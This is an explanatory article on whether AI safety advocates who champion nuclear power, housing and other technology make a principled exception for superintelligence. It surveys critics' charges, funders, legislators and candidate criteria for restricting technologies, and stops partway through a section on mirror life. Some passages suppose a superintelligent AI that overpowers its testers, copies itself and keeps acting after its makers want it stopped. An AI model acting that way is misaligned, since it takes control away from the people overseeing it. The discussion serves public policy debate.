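# Techno-optimism about everything except AI among AI safety advocates

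## The two charges against AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want research, rules or an outright halt to prevent it. Many of them, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are enthusiastic about most other technology. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone if built with present methods. On the book's website, they deny being anti-technology and say they publicly champion nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug faster.

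Critics make two opposite charges against AI safety advocates who are optimistic about other technology. Some say the advocates share an ideology with people who want to speed up AI. Others say their fear of AI is the old hostility to technology directed at a new target. The advocates reply that both charges are wrong, and that a person can want technology in general to advance while wanting to stop one or two particular technologies.

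### The groups

AI safety advocates, whom opponents call "doomers", disagree about how much restraint they want. Some do technical research, often inside the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and those being trained to surpass them). Others want laws on testing and release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some want an immediate halt to any work on superintelligence, and that advocates now recruit online influencers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration.

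Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Those who call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, follow Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos". Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future) at "zero or near zero", according to the philosopher Émile Torres in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an essay for Truthdig. Verdon wants civilization to capture ever more energy, from its planet, then its star, then its galaxy. He thinks the best means is probably artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Torres adds that most accelerationists are also libertarians, and think a thousand competing AIs would guard against a dangerous one better than any regulator. According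 to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the movement's founders also think that a monoculture has captured the tech world and that fear of the future could paralyse it.

Most outsiders first heard of the two camps in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. Prospect described the affair as an apparent debate between rival schools, doomers and accelerationists. Other journalists called the cautious side "effective altruists", a less precise label.

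Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members began around 2009 with global poverty. Many leading figures and funders later turned to longtermism, the view that how present actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics, and from there to AI. The movement is now a large source of money and people for AI safety. But many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, and the critic Molly White points out in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists. The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism".

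Two other movements supply much of the pro-technology programme that safety advocates often endorse. Progress studies examines what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to get more of it. The abundance agenda, which Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson made widely known with their 2025 book *Abundance*, aims to remove policy barriers to doing science and to building housing, energy and infrastructure. Neither commits its supporters to a view on AI, which makes them hard to classify. For example, in November 2025 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a debate called *AI Triad*, whose organisers sorted opinion into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. They invited a lawyer from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the harms of concentrated corporate power, and Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute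 to build "a culture of progress". By elimination, Crawford represented the accelerationists, but wanting a culture of progress is different from wanting a race to build AGI.

The skeptics in that scheme doubt both that AI will bring salvation and that it will bring doom. They care about how AI already affects workers, minorities and the distribution of power. Much of the charge of shared ideology comes from them.

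### Three claims inside "techno-optimism"

Techno-optimism ordinarily means the view that new technology usually makes life better and that societies should usually allow or encourage it. This view combines a claim about the past, a forecast and a policy, and much of the dispute over AI safety comes from people who accept one of these and assume the others follow.

All three appear in strong form in the best-known statement of techno-optimism, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). The claim about the past is that technology has been good so far. Andreessen credits it with ending starvation through the Green Revolution and answering pandemics with vaccines, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create, leaving the rest to everyone else. The forecast is that the next technology will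 probably be good too. Andreessen goes further and believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology caused.

Andreessen's policy is that nobody should hold technology back. He calls the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that nobody should deploy a new technology until its makers show it is safe, "deeply immoral". He lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. He believes slowing AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

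Inferring the forecast from the past assumes that the next technology resembles earlier ones in whatever made them turn out well. Inferring the policy from the forecast also assumes that people can live with or repair the damage when a technology turns out badly. Suppose an invention has a 95% chance of being good. The forecast is true of it, but whether to build it still depends on what happens in the other 5% of cases. Most people would answer differently if the bad outcome were human extinction than if it were a product recall.

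One can also hold the policy without the forecast, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for inventions that endanger only willing customers who understand the dangers. They write on the same If Anyone Builds It page that the decision about such a "mad invention" belongs to those customers. They are as positive as Andreessen about past technology, and think the world was better off for industrialisation even though London's coal smoke gave bystanders lung cancer. They reject both the forecast and the policy when applied to superintelligence.

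Torres uses "techno-optimistic" more narrowly in a Truthdig essay, applying it to accelerationists because they think the existential risk from AGI is very low or absent. Torres calls longtermists "techno-cautious" because many of them disagree. This usage depends only on beliefs about AGI, so Yudkowsky would not count as a techno-optimist, regardless of his views on nuclear power.

### The charges and the defence

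The forum post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the debate into doomers, boosters and realists, who correspond roughly to safety advocates, accelerationists and skeptics. On almost every important issue, two of the camps agree with each other and disagree with the third. Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing extremely quickly and that something like AGI could arrive within a few years. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. This is why safety advocates can face two opposite charges, looking like accelerationists to skeptics and like more people trying to get in the way to accelerationists.

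The shared-ideology charge is that AI safety advocates and accelerationists want the same technological future and disagree only about how likely AI is to destroy humanity on the way. Torres writes that on a five-by-five-foot map of ideologies, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, with AI ethics about three feet away. Torres calls the disagreement between accelerationists and effective altruists "a family dispute". On this account, both sides want civilization to grow as large as it can, spread into space and give rise to posthuman beings. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, traces this kinship through seven ideologies. The physicist and author Adam Becker makes a similar case in a book that *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews favorably. Becker calls the common creed the "ideology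 of technological salvation", the belief that if we align AI and avoid the apocalypse, we can leave the remaining problems to technology.

Some versions of the charge concern what the two camps expect, while Torres and Becker focus more on what the camps hope for. White objects that both assume a super-powerful AGI is close, which draws attention away from underpaid data workers and biased algorithms. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that boosters and doomers are flip sides of the same coin. These claims are weaker than Torres's, since people can dread what they expect. Much of the overlap is also undisputed. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the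 stars. The dispute is over whether assumptions like these form one ideology, and whether everyone who worries about AI holds them.

The charge of disguised hostility to technology is that concern about AI repeats old panics. Its proponents say that people greeted earlier inventions with the same alarm, that the alarm proved false or exaggerated, and that giving in to it did great harm. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen likened the fear of AI to a "moral panic" (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). Proponents usually cite nuclear power as the precedent. A 2026 opinion column in the Washington Examiner, *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition*, likens proposals for a legal moratorium on building AI data centers to the regulation that stopped American reactor construction, and offers "a misguided fear of the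 future" as the kindest explanation.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng draws the same comparison with more care. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear plants held back their construction, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. He says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he disagrees with them. He objects to organizations that look for whichever message will turn the public against AI. The nuclear precedent is an odd one to use against Yudkowsky and Soares, who agree with Ng about nuclear power. The charge could still be right, because people who reject one exaggerated fear can still accept another.

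The advocates answer both charges with the narrow exception, the position that technology should usually be free to advance but that frontier AI, and perhaps a few other things, should be limited. Yudkowsky and Soares justify it by what they call "scope". They distinguish between gambling with one's own life, with the lives of customers, with the lives of bystanders, and with the whole human species. They accept some gambles of the first three kinds, as the coal example shows, but reject superintelligence because it is a gamble of the fourth kind, and all the more because they think the odds are awful and the science immature. Someone who takes this position agrees with Andreessen about most of the economy and with many skeptics that governments should restrain the AI companies, but does not share the reasons of either.

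### What would tell the three apart

A safety advocate's support for nuclear power, faster drug trials and more housing is evidence against the charge of general hostility to technology, but not against the charge of shared ideology. If anything, it supports the second charge, since Torres's point is that these advocates love technology and growth. It is equally consistent with the view that they make a narrow exception for AI. Two other kinds of evidence better distinguish between these explanations.

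One way to test the two charges is to look at how advocates act when their commitments conflict. A data center moratorium would slow frontier AI by blocking construction, something supporters of the abundance agenda oppose everywhere else. Someone most loyal to the accelerationists' vision of the future should find reasons to keep building once caution requires large sacrifices. Someone who dislikes technology should welcome the moratorium and every argument for it, including those about noise and water. Someone who supports technology in general but makes a narrow exception for frontier AI should look for a rule that restricts the training of frontier systems without restricting ordinary building, and should admit that slowing AI would also delay cures. Real choices will be less clear, because a campaigner may back a crude measure when no precise one is available. The reasons people give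 at the time, and whether they would drop the measure for a better one, therefore matter as much as how they vote.

The other test is consistency across technologies. If the rule is that nobody may gamble with the whole species, it should rule out some research on engineered pathogens as well as AI, and allow technologies that frighten the public without endangering humanity. Nuclear power is a fair test of this, but cheap housing is a poor one because hardly anybody is afraid of it. Support from before the argument about AI is stronger evidence than support declared in response to it. The page by Yudkowsky and Soares is such a response, and in it they are describing themselves. They do note, however, that some of the positions are unpopular with the readers they expect, so they had something to lose by stating them.

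When Ng hears an argument against AI, he applies his own test, asking whether the speaker holds a consistent position or is promoting whatever will sway the public that month. He cites a large British study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI. Warnings of extinction largely failed, warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. An advocate who fears extinction but campaigns on water use would fail Ng's test, even if the fear is sincere.

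## Which technologies safety advocates support, and how widely

Several prominent AI safety advocates have said publicly which other technologies they want, and since 2015 one of the largest funders of AI safety has also paid for campaigns to build more homes. Nobody appears to have measured how common such support is among less prominent advocates. Public statements are the weakest evidence of support because they take little effort. Grants, unpaid work and legislation are better evidence, though people can have many reasons for each.

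### What advocates say

On the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares list nuclear energy, human challenge trials, cryonics, and human intelligence augmentation. Cryonics means preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Human intelligence augmentation means making people more intelligent, for example by genetic engineering.

Nuclear power and challenge trials are common causes in progress studies, whose supporters tend to think regulators are too cautious about both. Cryonics and augmentation have a much smaller following. They belong to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Transhumanism is one of the seven ideologies that Gebru and Torres trace. Yudkowsky and Soares list all four causes to answer the charge of hostility to technology, but critics who allege a shared ideology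 can use cryonics and augmentation to support their case.

Their support for augmentation is also tied to their fear of AI. Yudkowsky supports it partly because he thinks more intelligent people might work out how to make superintelligence safe. Cryonics is better evidence that they like technology in general. Yudkowsky was urging people to sign up for it in 2008, long before national politicians argued about AI.

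Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who quit his job to work on one of the dangers he sees in AI, has a more conventional list: new housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He thinks people did real harm by dwelling on their drawbacks, and says that by temperament and culture he favors better technology and building things. He worries most that AI will let ordinary people create pandemics, make totalitarian surveillance easier to sustain, and gradually take control of critical systems without adequate safeguards. But he rejects some common complaints about AI, such as its use of energy and water. He thinks these effects are much smaller than critics suppose and that societies can build solar power and desalination plants. He is unsure how far to argue with people who want AI slowed for reasons he rejects.

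The leaders of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety, take a similar view. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen argue that fear has led to undue restrictions on nuclear energy, and that resistance to vaccines and genetically modified crops has little basis. They think the rules on ethical review of research often delay harmless studies for months. They also think the US government was plausibly too lax in 2017, when it lifted a ban on funding some gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more contagious or deadly. (It restored the ban in May 2025.) Their caution therefore covers engineered pathogens as well as AI, as a consistent version of the narrow exception requires.

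### Coefficient Giving's two programmes

Coefficient Giving changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The organization's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism.

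Open Philanthropy began funding both AI safety and housing reform in 2015. The housing money went to the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more homes. The grants were small at first, but by April 2019 they included $2 million over two years for one campaign group, according to *California YIMBY* (2019). In 2021 Open Philanthropy also began funding innovation policy, which aims to change how governments fund and regulate science. It was a founding donor of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on this.

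In March 2025 it combined the two lines of work in an Abundance and Growth Fund, committing to spend at least $120 million over three years (Berger and Reid, 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*). Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, promised $60 million. Other private donors matched it, including Patrick Collison, who helped launch progress studies. The fund now covers housing, innovation policy and clean energy infrastructure, with a newer interest in reforming clinical trials and making governments more capable (Coefficient Giving, *Abundance and Growth*).

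One grantee, Open New York, helped to pass "City of Yes", New York City's biggest change to its zoning rules since 1961. The city's planning department expects the change to produce 80,000 additional homes over 15 years. Berger and Reid also say that their organisation, a leading funder of AI safety, supported Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute in its early days. Crawford stood in for accelerationists at Harvard's debate on AI.

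The following sums come from Berger and Reid and from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Programme | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Housing reform | 2015 to March 2025 | almost $27 million |
| Innovation policy | 2021 to March 2025 | over $20 million |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | three years from March 2025 | at least $120 million |
| AI safety and security | 2024 | $168 million |
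| AI safety and security | 2025 | $351 million |
| AI safety and security | 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) |
| Biosecurity | 2024 | $30 million |
| Biosecurity | 2025 | $65 million |
| Biosecurity | 2026, part of the year | over $150 million |

The growth fund's minimum averages $40 million a year. Coefficient Giving spent about nine times as much on AI safety in 2025 and expects to spend about 25 times as much in 2026. In March 2026, Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI spending might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend.

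These figures leave out some of Coefficient Giving's pro-technology spending, because it counts medical research separately from its growth fund. It supported the late-stage trials of R21, a malaria vaccine that health services are now giving to children, and it supports a late-stage trial of a tuberculosis vaccine. It also funds research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, in this case the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The idea of releasing self-spreading genes into the wild tends to alarm people, so this grant is stronger evidence against a general fear of technology than support for building apartments is. The organisation also funds some uses of AI, including the chemist David Baker's work on designing vaccines with it.

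Berger and Oehlsen attribute the imbalance to what others already fund. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and weaker reasons to make it safe, since everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Berger and Oehlsen expect the median outcome of advances in AI to be good, probably very good, but they spend mainly on preventing bad outcomes because those could be so much worse and few others fund this work.

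The same reasoning makes Berger and Oehlsen selective about rules for AI. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, they write that they often find regulation aimed at smaller harms too restrictive and are usually sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. Their exception to techno-optimism therefore covers only catastrophic misuse of AI, loss of human control over it, and upheaval too fast for institutions to handle.

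But an organisation can fund two causes without the same people believing in both. Berger made some of the first housing grants as the officer in charge of American policy. In his 2025 letter he writes that he at first doubted his colleagues' work on AI was as important, or as likely to succeed, as they thought, but changed his mind as AI kept advancing faster than he expected. So the housing programme began alongside the work of people who feared AI, not as one of their projects, in an organisation that deliberately spreads its money across different views of how to do good. Berger has also said that the balance between causes increasingly reflects what different donors want, and half of the growth fund's money came from outside Good Ventures.

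The two programmes have since moved closer together. According to Coefficient Giving, Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, now oversees both its growth fund and its work on American AI policy. Berger favoured building before he worried much about AI, and he continued to favour it after he became more worried.

Some of Coefficient Giving's future funding may come from people who build frontier AI. Smith calls the organisation a favourite of executives at Anthropic, who could become large donors once the company goes public. Berger told him that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has basically no idea how much money will come in.

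### Shipping law, housing law and AI law

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI and its dangers, also founded Balsa Research, a nonprofit that tries to repeal or improve laws that hold back the American economy. Its main target is the Jones Act of 1920, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be built, owned and crewed by Americans. The law was meant to protect American shipping, but Mowshowitz says in *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* that it destroyed the industry, and that the country now builds almost no oceangoing ships. According to Balsa Research, less than 4% of domestic freight moves by water.

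Balsa spent only about $143,000 in 2025, according to Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025). This included $87,000 in wages for two part-time staff and $45,000 in grants to academics. Mowshowitz advises it without pay. That year the office of the US Trade Representative proposed restrictions like the Jones Act's on up to 20% of American exports by sea. Industry lobbyists were fighting a different part of the plan, a fee of several million dollars on Chinese-built ships. Balsa submitted a comment and testified against the export rule, and officials dropped nearly all of it. Balsa takes part of the credit. It would also like to reform federal housing policy and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but it plans to stay with shipping unless donors give much more.

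Somebody who works unpaid on shipping law presumably cares about it, since the work brings him little attention from people interested in AI. It also shows that he firmly supports fewer barriers to trade and construction. But like support for cheap housing, it is a poor test of how he feels about technologies that frighten people.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, is the clearest case among legislators. KQED's *Scott Wiener Passed Laws Making It Easier to Build in California* credits him more than any other legislator with the state's turn towards building homes, even where local governments and neighbourhood groups object. Mother Jones' *Scott Wiener Defeated California’s NIMBYs* (2025) calls him "something of a celebrity" among people who follow housing. His law SB 79, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, allows taller apartment buildings near public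 transport stops.

Wiener has been just as persistent about AI. In 2024 the legislature passed his SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder bill, SB 53. It requires developers of powerful AI systems to disclose how they manage safety risks, protects employees who report dangers, and sets up a process for reporting catastrophic incidents (Broadband Breakfast, *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat*, 2025). The law also started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to give people outside the largest AI developers more computing power.

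In November 2026 San Francisco elected Scott Wiener to the House seat Nancy Pelosi is leaving. He defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, has a longer record on AI than on housing. He sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to have a plan for preventing harms such as automated crime and bioweapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. His plan for Congress went further, proposing independent safety tests for powerful models and an "AI dividend" funded by taxes on large AI companies, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). On housing, the evidence is mostly his own statements. In a post archived by the University of Pittsburgh, he complains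 that the only way to get an apartment in New York is to win a lottery, and calls for "an abundance of new housing". He told West Side Rag that the RAISE Act was one of his 28 bills in a year, and that he wanted to take his work on AI and housing to Washington.

Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat to a fellow assemblyman, Micah Lasher (Strauss 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). During the race, Leading the Future, a campaign group funded partly by Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, ran attack ads against him. Axios reported in February that the group had raised more than $125 million and spent $1 million on a single ad against him. His support for building homes evidently did not outweigh his views on AI for those donors.

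These records show that a politician can push for more building and for limits on AI at the same time. They are weak evidence of how either man would treat a technology that voters fear, and politicians from San Francisco and Manhattan have an obvious reason to promise homes, whatever they think of technology. Their AI laws are also much milder than the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, since both leave companies free to train frontier AI.

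Wiener and Coefficient Giving are not independent examples, either. Berger says in his letter that the organisation's grantees led the campaign for SB 79, the housing law. Berger and Oehlsen name SB 53 among the kinds of AI policy they find valuable. Much of the evidence for the pattern comes from this same network of donors and campaigners, so its members should not be counted as separate confirmations.

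### How typical these advocates are

The advocates named so far are easy to find because they write, give money or pass laws in public. People who like building things may also be more likely to start think tanks and blogs. If so, the best-known advocates will be more enthusiastic about technology than other advocates.

A survey could correct for this, but no published survey appears to relate concern about AI to views on nuclear power, genetically modified crops or economic growth among groups such as effective altruists, AI researchers, and readers of the websites LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, where people have discussed AI risk for years. Without one, the claim that most AI safety advocates favour nuclear power is a plausible guess.

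Even a good survey could be used to support opposing arguments. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of LessWrong readers who worry about AI support nuclear power, as do 90% of readers who don't worry about AI. A defender could truthfully say that worried readers overwhelmingly support nuclear power, while a critic could point out that they support it less than other readers do. To find out whether a general dislike of technology produces the worry, researchers would have to compare people who are alike in other ways, such as occupation and politics, since programmers, for example, may like nuclear power whatever they think of AI.

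Some evidence about AI researchers comes from individual cases rather than surveys. Berger and Oehlsen point out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have all turned their work towards AI safety. All three spent decades advancing AI, so their alarm is hard to attribute to a lifelong distaste for technology. Three examples cannot establish what the average researcher thinks, but they do show that people who helped create AI can come to worry about it.

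When Open Philanthropy announced its growth fund, several effective altruists asked whether making rich American cities cheaper could do as much good per dollar as the movement's usual causes. Some had assumed that a fund for growth would work in poor countries. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy wanted each dollar to do about 2,100 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. On that scale it valued one extra home in an expensive American city at just over $400,000, so a housing grant passed if it led to a new home for every $200 or so. Most of the doubts were about value for money, and hardly anyone objected to growth itself. The comments suggest that many effective altruists would accept the abundance agenda as good policy without making it a cause of their own, though people who comment on an announcement are a poor sample of a movement.

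Many more people worry about AI than belong to any safety group. Kaufman reports that about twice as many Americans expect AI to have a negative effect as a positive one. Many of them are probably worried about something other than extinction. The objections Kaufman hears and finds weak concern energy and water, unreliable answers, the future of art and the automation of people's tasks. The British study Ng cites supports this.

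Worry about AI may go with wider distrust of technology among the public, even if the two are unrelated among safety advocates. Somebody who dislikes AI because data centers use water might well dislike a nuclear plant or a field of genetically modified maize for similar reasons. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require asking a national sample about several technologies at once. If it is right, critics who say that fear of AI is hostility to technology would have a point about many voters but still be wrong about Yudkowsky or Berger.

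Some people who warn of a catastrophe from AI do not fit the pattern. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has said that humans could lose control of AI. In his 2020 presidential campaign he also promised to stop the construction of new nuclear plants and the renewal of licences for old ones, and he has long pressed for labels on genetically modified food. Yudkowsky and Soares would mostly reject his wariness of other technologies.

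On the right, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Joe Allen, the transhumanism editor of Bannon's programme, *War Room*, wrote a book against transhumanism. Bannon and Yudkowsky both want to stop superintelligence, but Yudkowsky also wants to make humans more intelligent, which Allen regards as part of the same threat.

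Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, is harder to classify. He became known for criticising social media, and he presents AI as a larger case of the same failure, in which companies race to release products before anyone understands their effects. He does not oppose technology, but he also does not treat AI as an exception, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligent AI "a very unusual case" on the If Anyone Builds It page.

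## What would make AI a principled exception

Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligent AI a very unusual case, but people can say that about any exception they want to make. A homeowner who supports new apartments everywhere except on her own street will have reasons why her street is unusual. Philosophers use the term special pleading for exempting one case from a rule without naming a difference that matters. An exception for AI is principled if it follows from a criterion that can be stated without mentioning AI, and if the people who hold that criterion apply it to other technologies even when they dislike the result. Advocates who never applied their criterion elsewhere would damage their credibility more than their argument, because the criterion could still be sound.

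### Five candidate criteria

Yudkowsky and Soares rank gambles by who bears the risk, from one's own life up to the whole species. This scale mixes consent with size. Customers who understand a danger have consented to it, unlike bystanders. But lack of consent cannot be their reason for ruling out superintelligence, because they approve of London's industrialisation, and nobody asked the Londoners who died of lung cancer. They seem to let benefits to society outweigh harm to bystanders, and to stop, or almost stop, doing so when everyone could die. One reason to draw the line there is that extinction leaves nobody to recover. People who survive a disaster can sue, vote and demand better rules, and their society still has whatever the technology was good for.

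Read literally, the criterion would forbid almost everything, since most inventions have some tiny chance of contributing to extinction. It needs a minimum probability, and where people set that minimum will depend on how much they value a technology's benefits.

Irreversibility is a broader criterion. An escaped pathogen or an invasive species can be impossible to recall. But some excellent things are irreversible too, such as the eradication of smallpox or the publication of a scientific discovery. Irreversibility is a reason for caution only when the result might be very bad, so applying this criterion also requires judging how much harm is possible.

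Another criterion is whether people can learn from failures. Many technologies, such as boilers and aircraft, became safe because investigators found out why they failed and engineers changed the next design. A technology is exceptional on this criterion if its first serious failure could leave nobody able to fix the fault. People who accept the criterion still disagree about whether AI meets it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, and that what they learn may not hold once it is strong enough. People who expect AI to improve gradually reply that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that researchers can study.

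It also matters whether a thing acts or spreads by itself. A coal furnace goes out when people stop shovelling, but bacteria multiply without anyone's help, and an AI system that pursues goals and can copy itself might also carry on after its makers wanted it to stop. This criterion isn't enough on its own, because it would also rule out harmless things such as sourdough starter.

The last criterion is the immaturity of the field, which *If Anyone Builds It* also cites against superintelligence. In an immature field, people cannot reliably predict what their inventions will do. AI companies train their systems on data rather than designing each part, and they often cannot explain why a system behaves as it does. Aviation was also immature in 1905, but it endangered only a few people. An exception based on immaturity should also end when the science improves.

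The criteria work better in combination. A defensible rule for any technology, not just AI, would be to limit it when a plausible failure would endanger humanity as a whole and nobody could reverse the failure or learn from it in time. The other two criteria, self-spreading and immaturity, matter because they make such a failure more likely.

### Eleven technologies

The entries below are rough judgements about the worst plausible failure of each technology. "Reversible" means that people could stop the damage, though not undo any deaths. The last row follows the view of advocates such as Yudkowsky and Soares.

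| Technology | Who bears the risk | Reversible | Can people learn from failures? | Acts or spreads by itself | Immature field | Exceptional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal in industrial London | Bystanders | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear power | Bystanders | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Perhaps the species | No | A little | No | No | Yes |
| Genetically modified crops | Bystanders | Mostly | Yes | A little | No | No |
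| Challenge trials | Volunteers | Mostly | Yes | A little | No | No |
| The riskiest gain-of-function research | Much of the species | No | A little | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | The species | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gene drives in mosquitoes | Bystanders in several countries | Barely | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Self-driving cars | Bystanders | Yes | Yes | Acts | Partly | No |
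| Today's chatbots | Users and bystanders | Mostly | Yes | Some act | Yes | Mostly not |
| Superintelligence | The species | No | No | Acts, might copy itself | Yes | Yes |

Coal meets the criterion partly because of effects people did not foresee. Victorian Londoners could see the smoke, which Parliament later cleared with the Clean Air Act of 1956, but they did not know that carbon dioxide would warm the planet and that the bystanders would eventually include everyone alive. Few climate scientists expect warming to cause extinction, so coal still falls short of the top of the scale, but it ranks higher than anyone at the time would have placed it. Anyone who applies the criterion to a new technology has to judge it in advance and may underestimate its harm in the same way.

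Nuclear weapons qualify as an exception and nuclear power does not, though they share much of their physics. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 was a disaster for a region, and engineers afterwards modified other reactors of the same type. A full nuclear war would leave no such chance to correct mistakes. Weapons do nothing by themselves and physicists understand them well, so a technology need not spread itself or be immature to qualify. The two cases overlap, because some equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Someone who applies the rule consistently should want many more reactors and strict controls on that equipment.

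Gene drives are a hard case because they spread by design, cross borders without the consent of neighbouring countries, and might be impossible to recall after release. Yet Coefficient Giving, which spends heavily to prevent catastrophes, funds research on them. This is consistent if what matters most is how much harm a technology could do as it spreads. A drive that spreads through one species of mosquito might damage an ecosystem, but it has no obvious way to kill off humanity. Someone who cared most about irreversibility or consent would still object, and funding research does not settle when a release would be acceptable.

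Self-driving cars make decisions by themselves and can kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, two features that also frighten people about AI. But each crash is small, investigators can reconstruct it, and a company can take its cars off the road. Challenge trials pass for similar reasons, so long as researchers stop volunteers from infecting other people. The rule would forbid a trial with a highly contagious, untreatable pathogen, because it would put everybody at risk and not just the volunteers. Genetically modified crops can pass genes to neighbouring plants, but farmers can mostly stop planting a variety that turns out badly.

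Most uses of today's chatbots also pass. Chatbots can mislead users or help fraudsters, which justifies ordinary laws about products and crime. But the best chatbots run on frontier AI, and their makers are training successors meant to surpass them. A chatbot could also become an exception by helping someone with one of the biological items in the table. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) reports that AI models now outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting laboratory work. A consistent rule would restrict that kind of help without restricting translation, coding or homework.

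Technology to make humans more intelligent, which Yudkowsky and Soares champion, is a harder case for them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, warns that such technology may help people deal with a rogue AI but may also create new opportunities for misuse. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI before he began to doubt the wisdom of it, shares much of their fear. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that genetic changes take a generation to have much effect, which leaves time to notice problems. That is a reasonable answer for genetic changes, but it wouldn't apply to a brain implant that worked within a week.

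### Mirror life

The biological rows test whether anyone applies such a rule outside AI, and mirror life is the closest parallel. Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would reverse both. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years. It also reports that no group is known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

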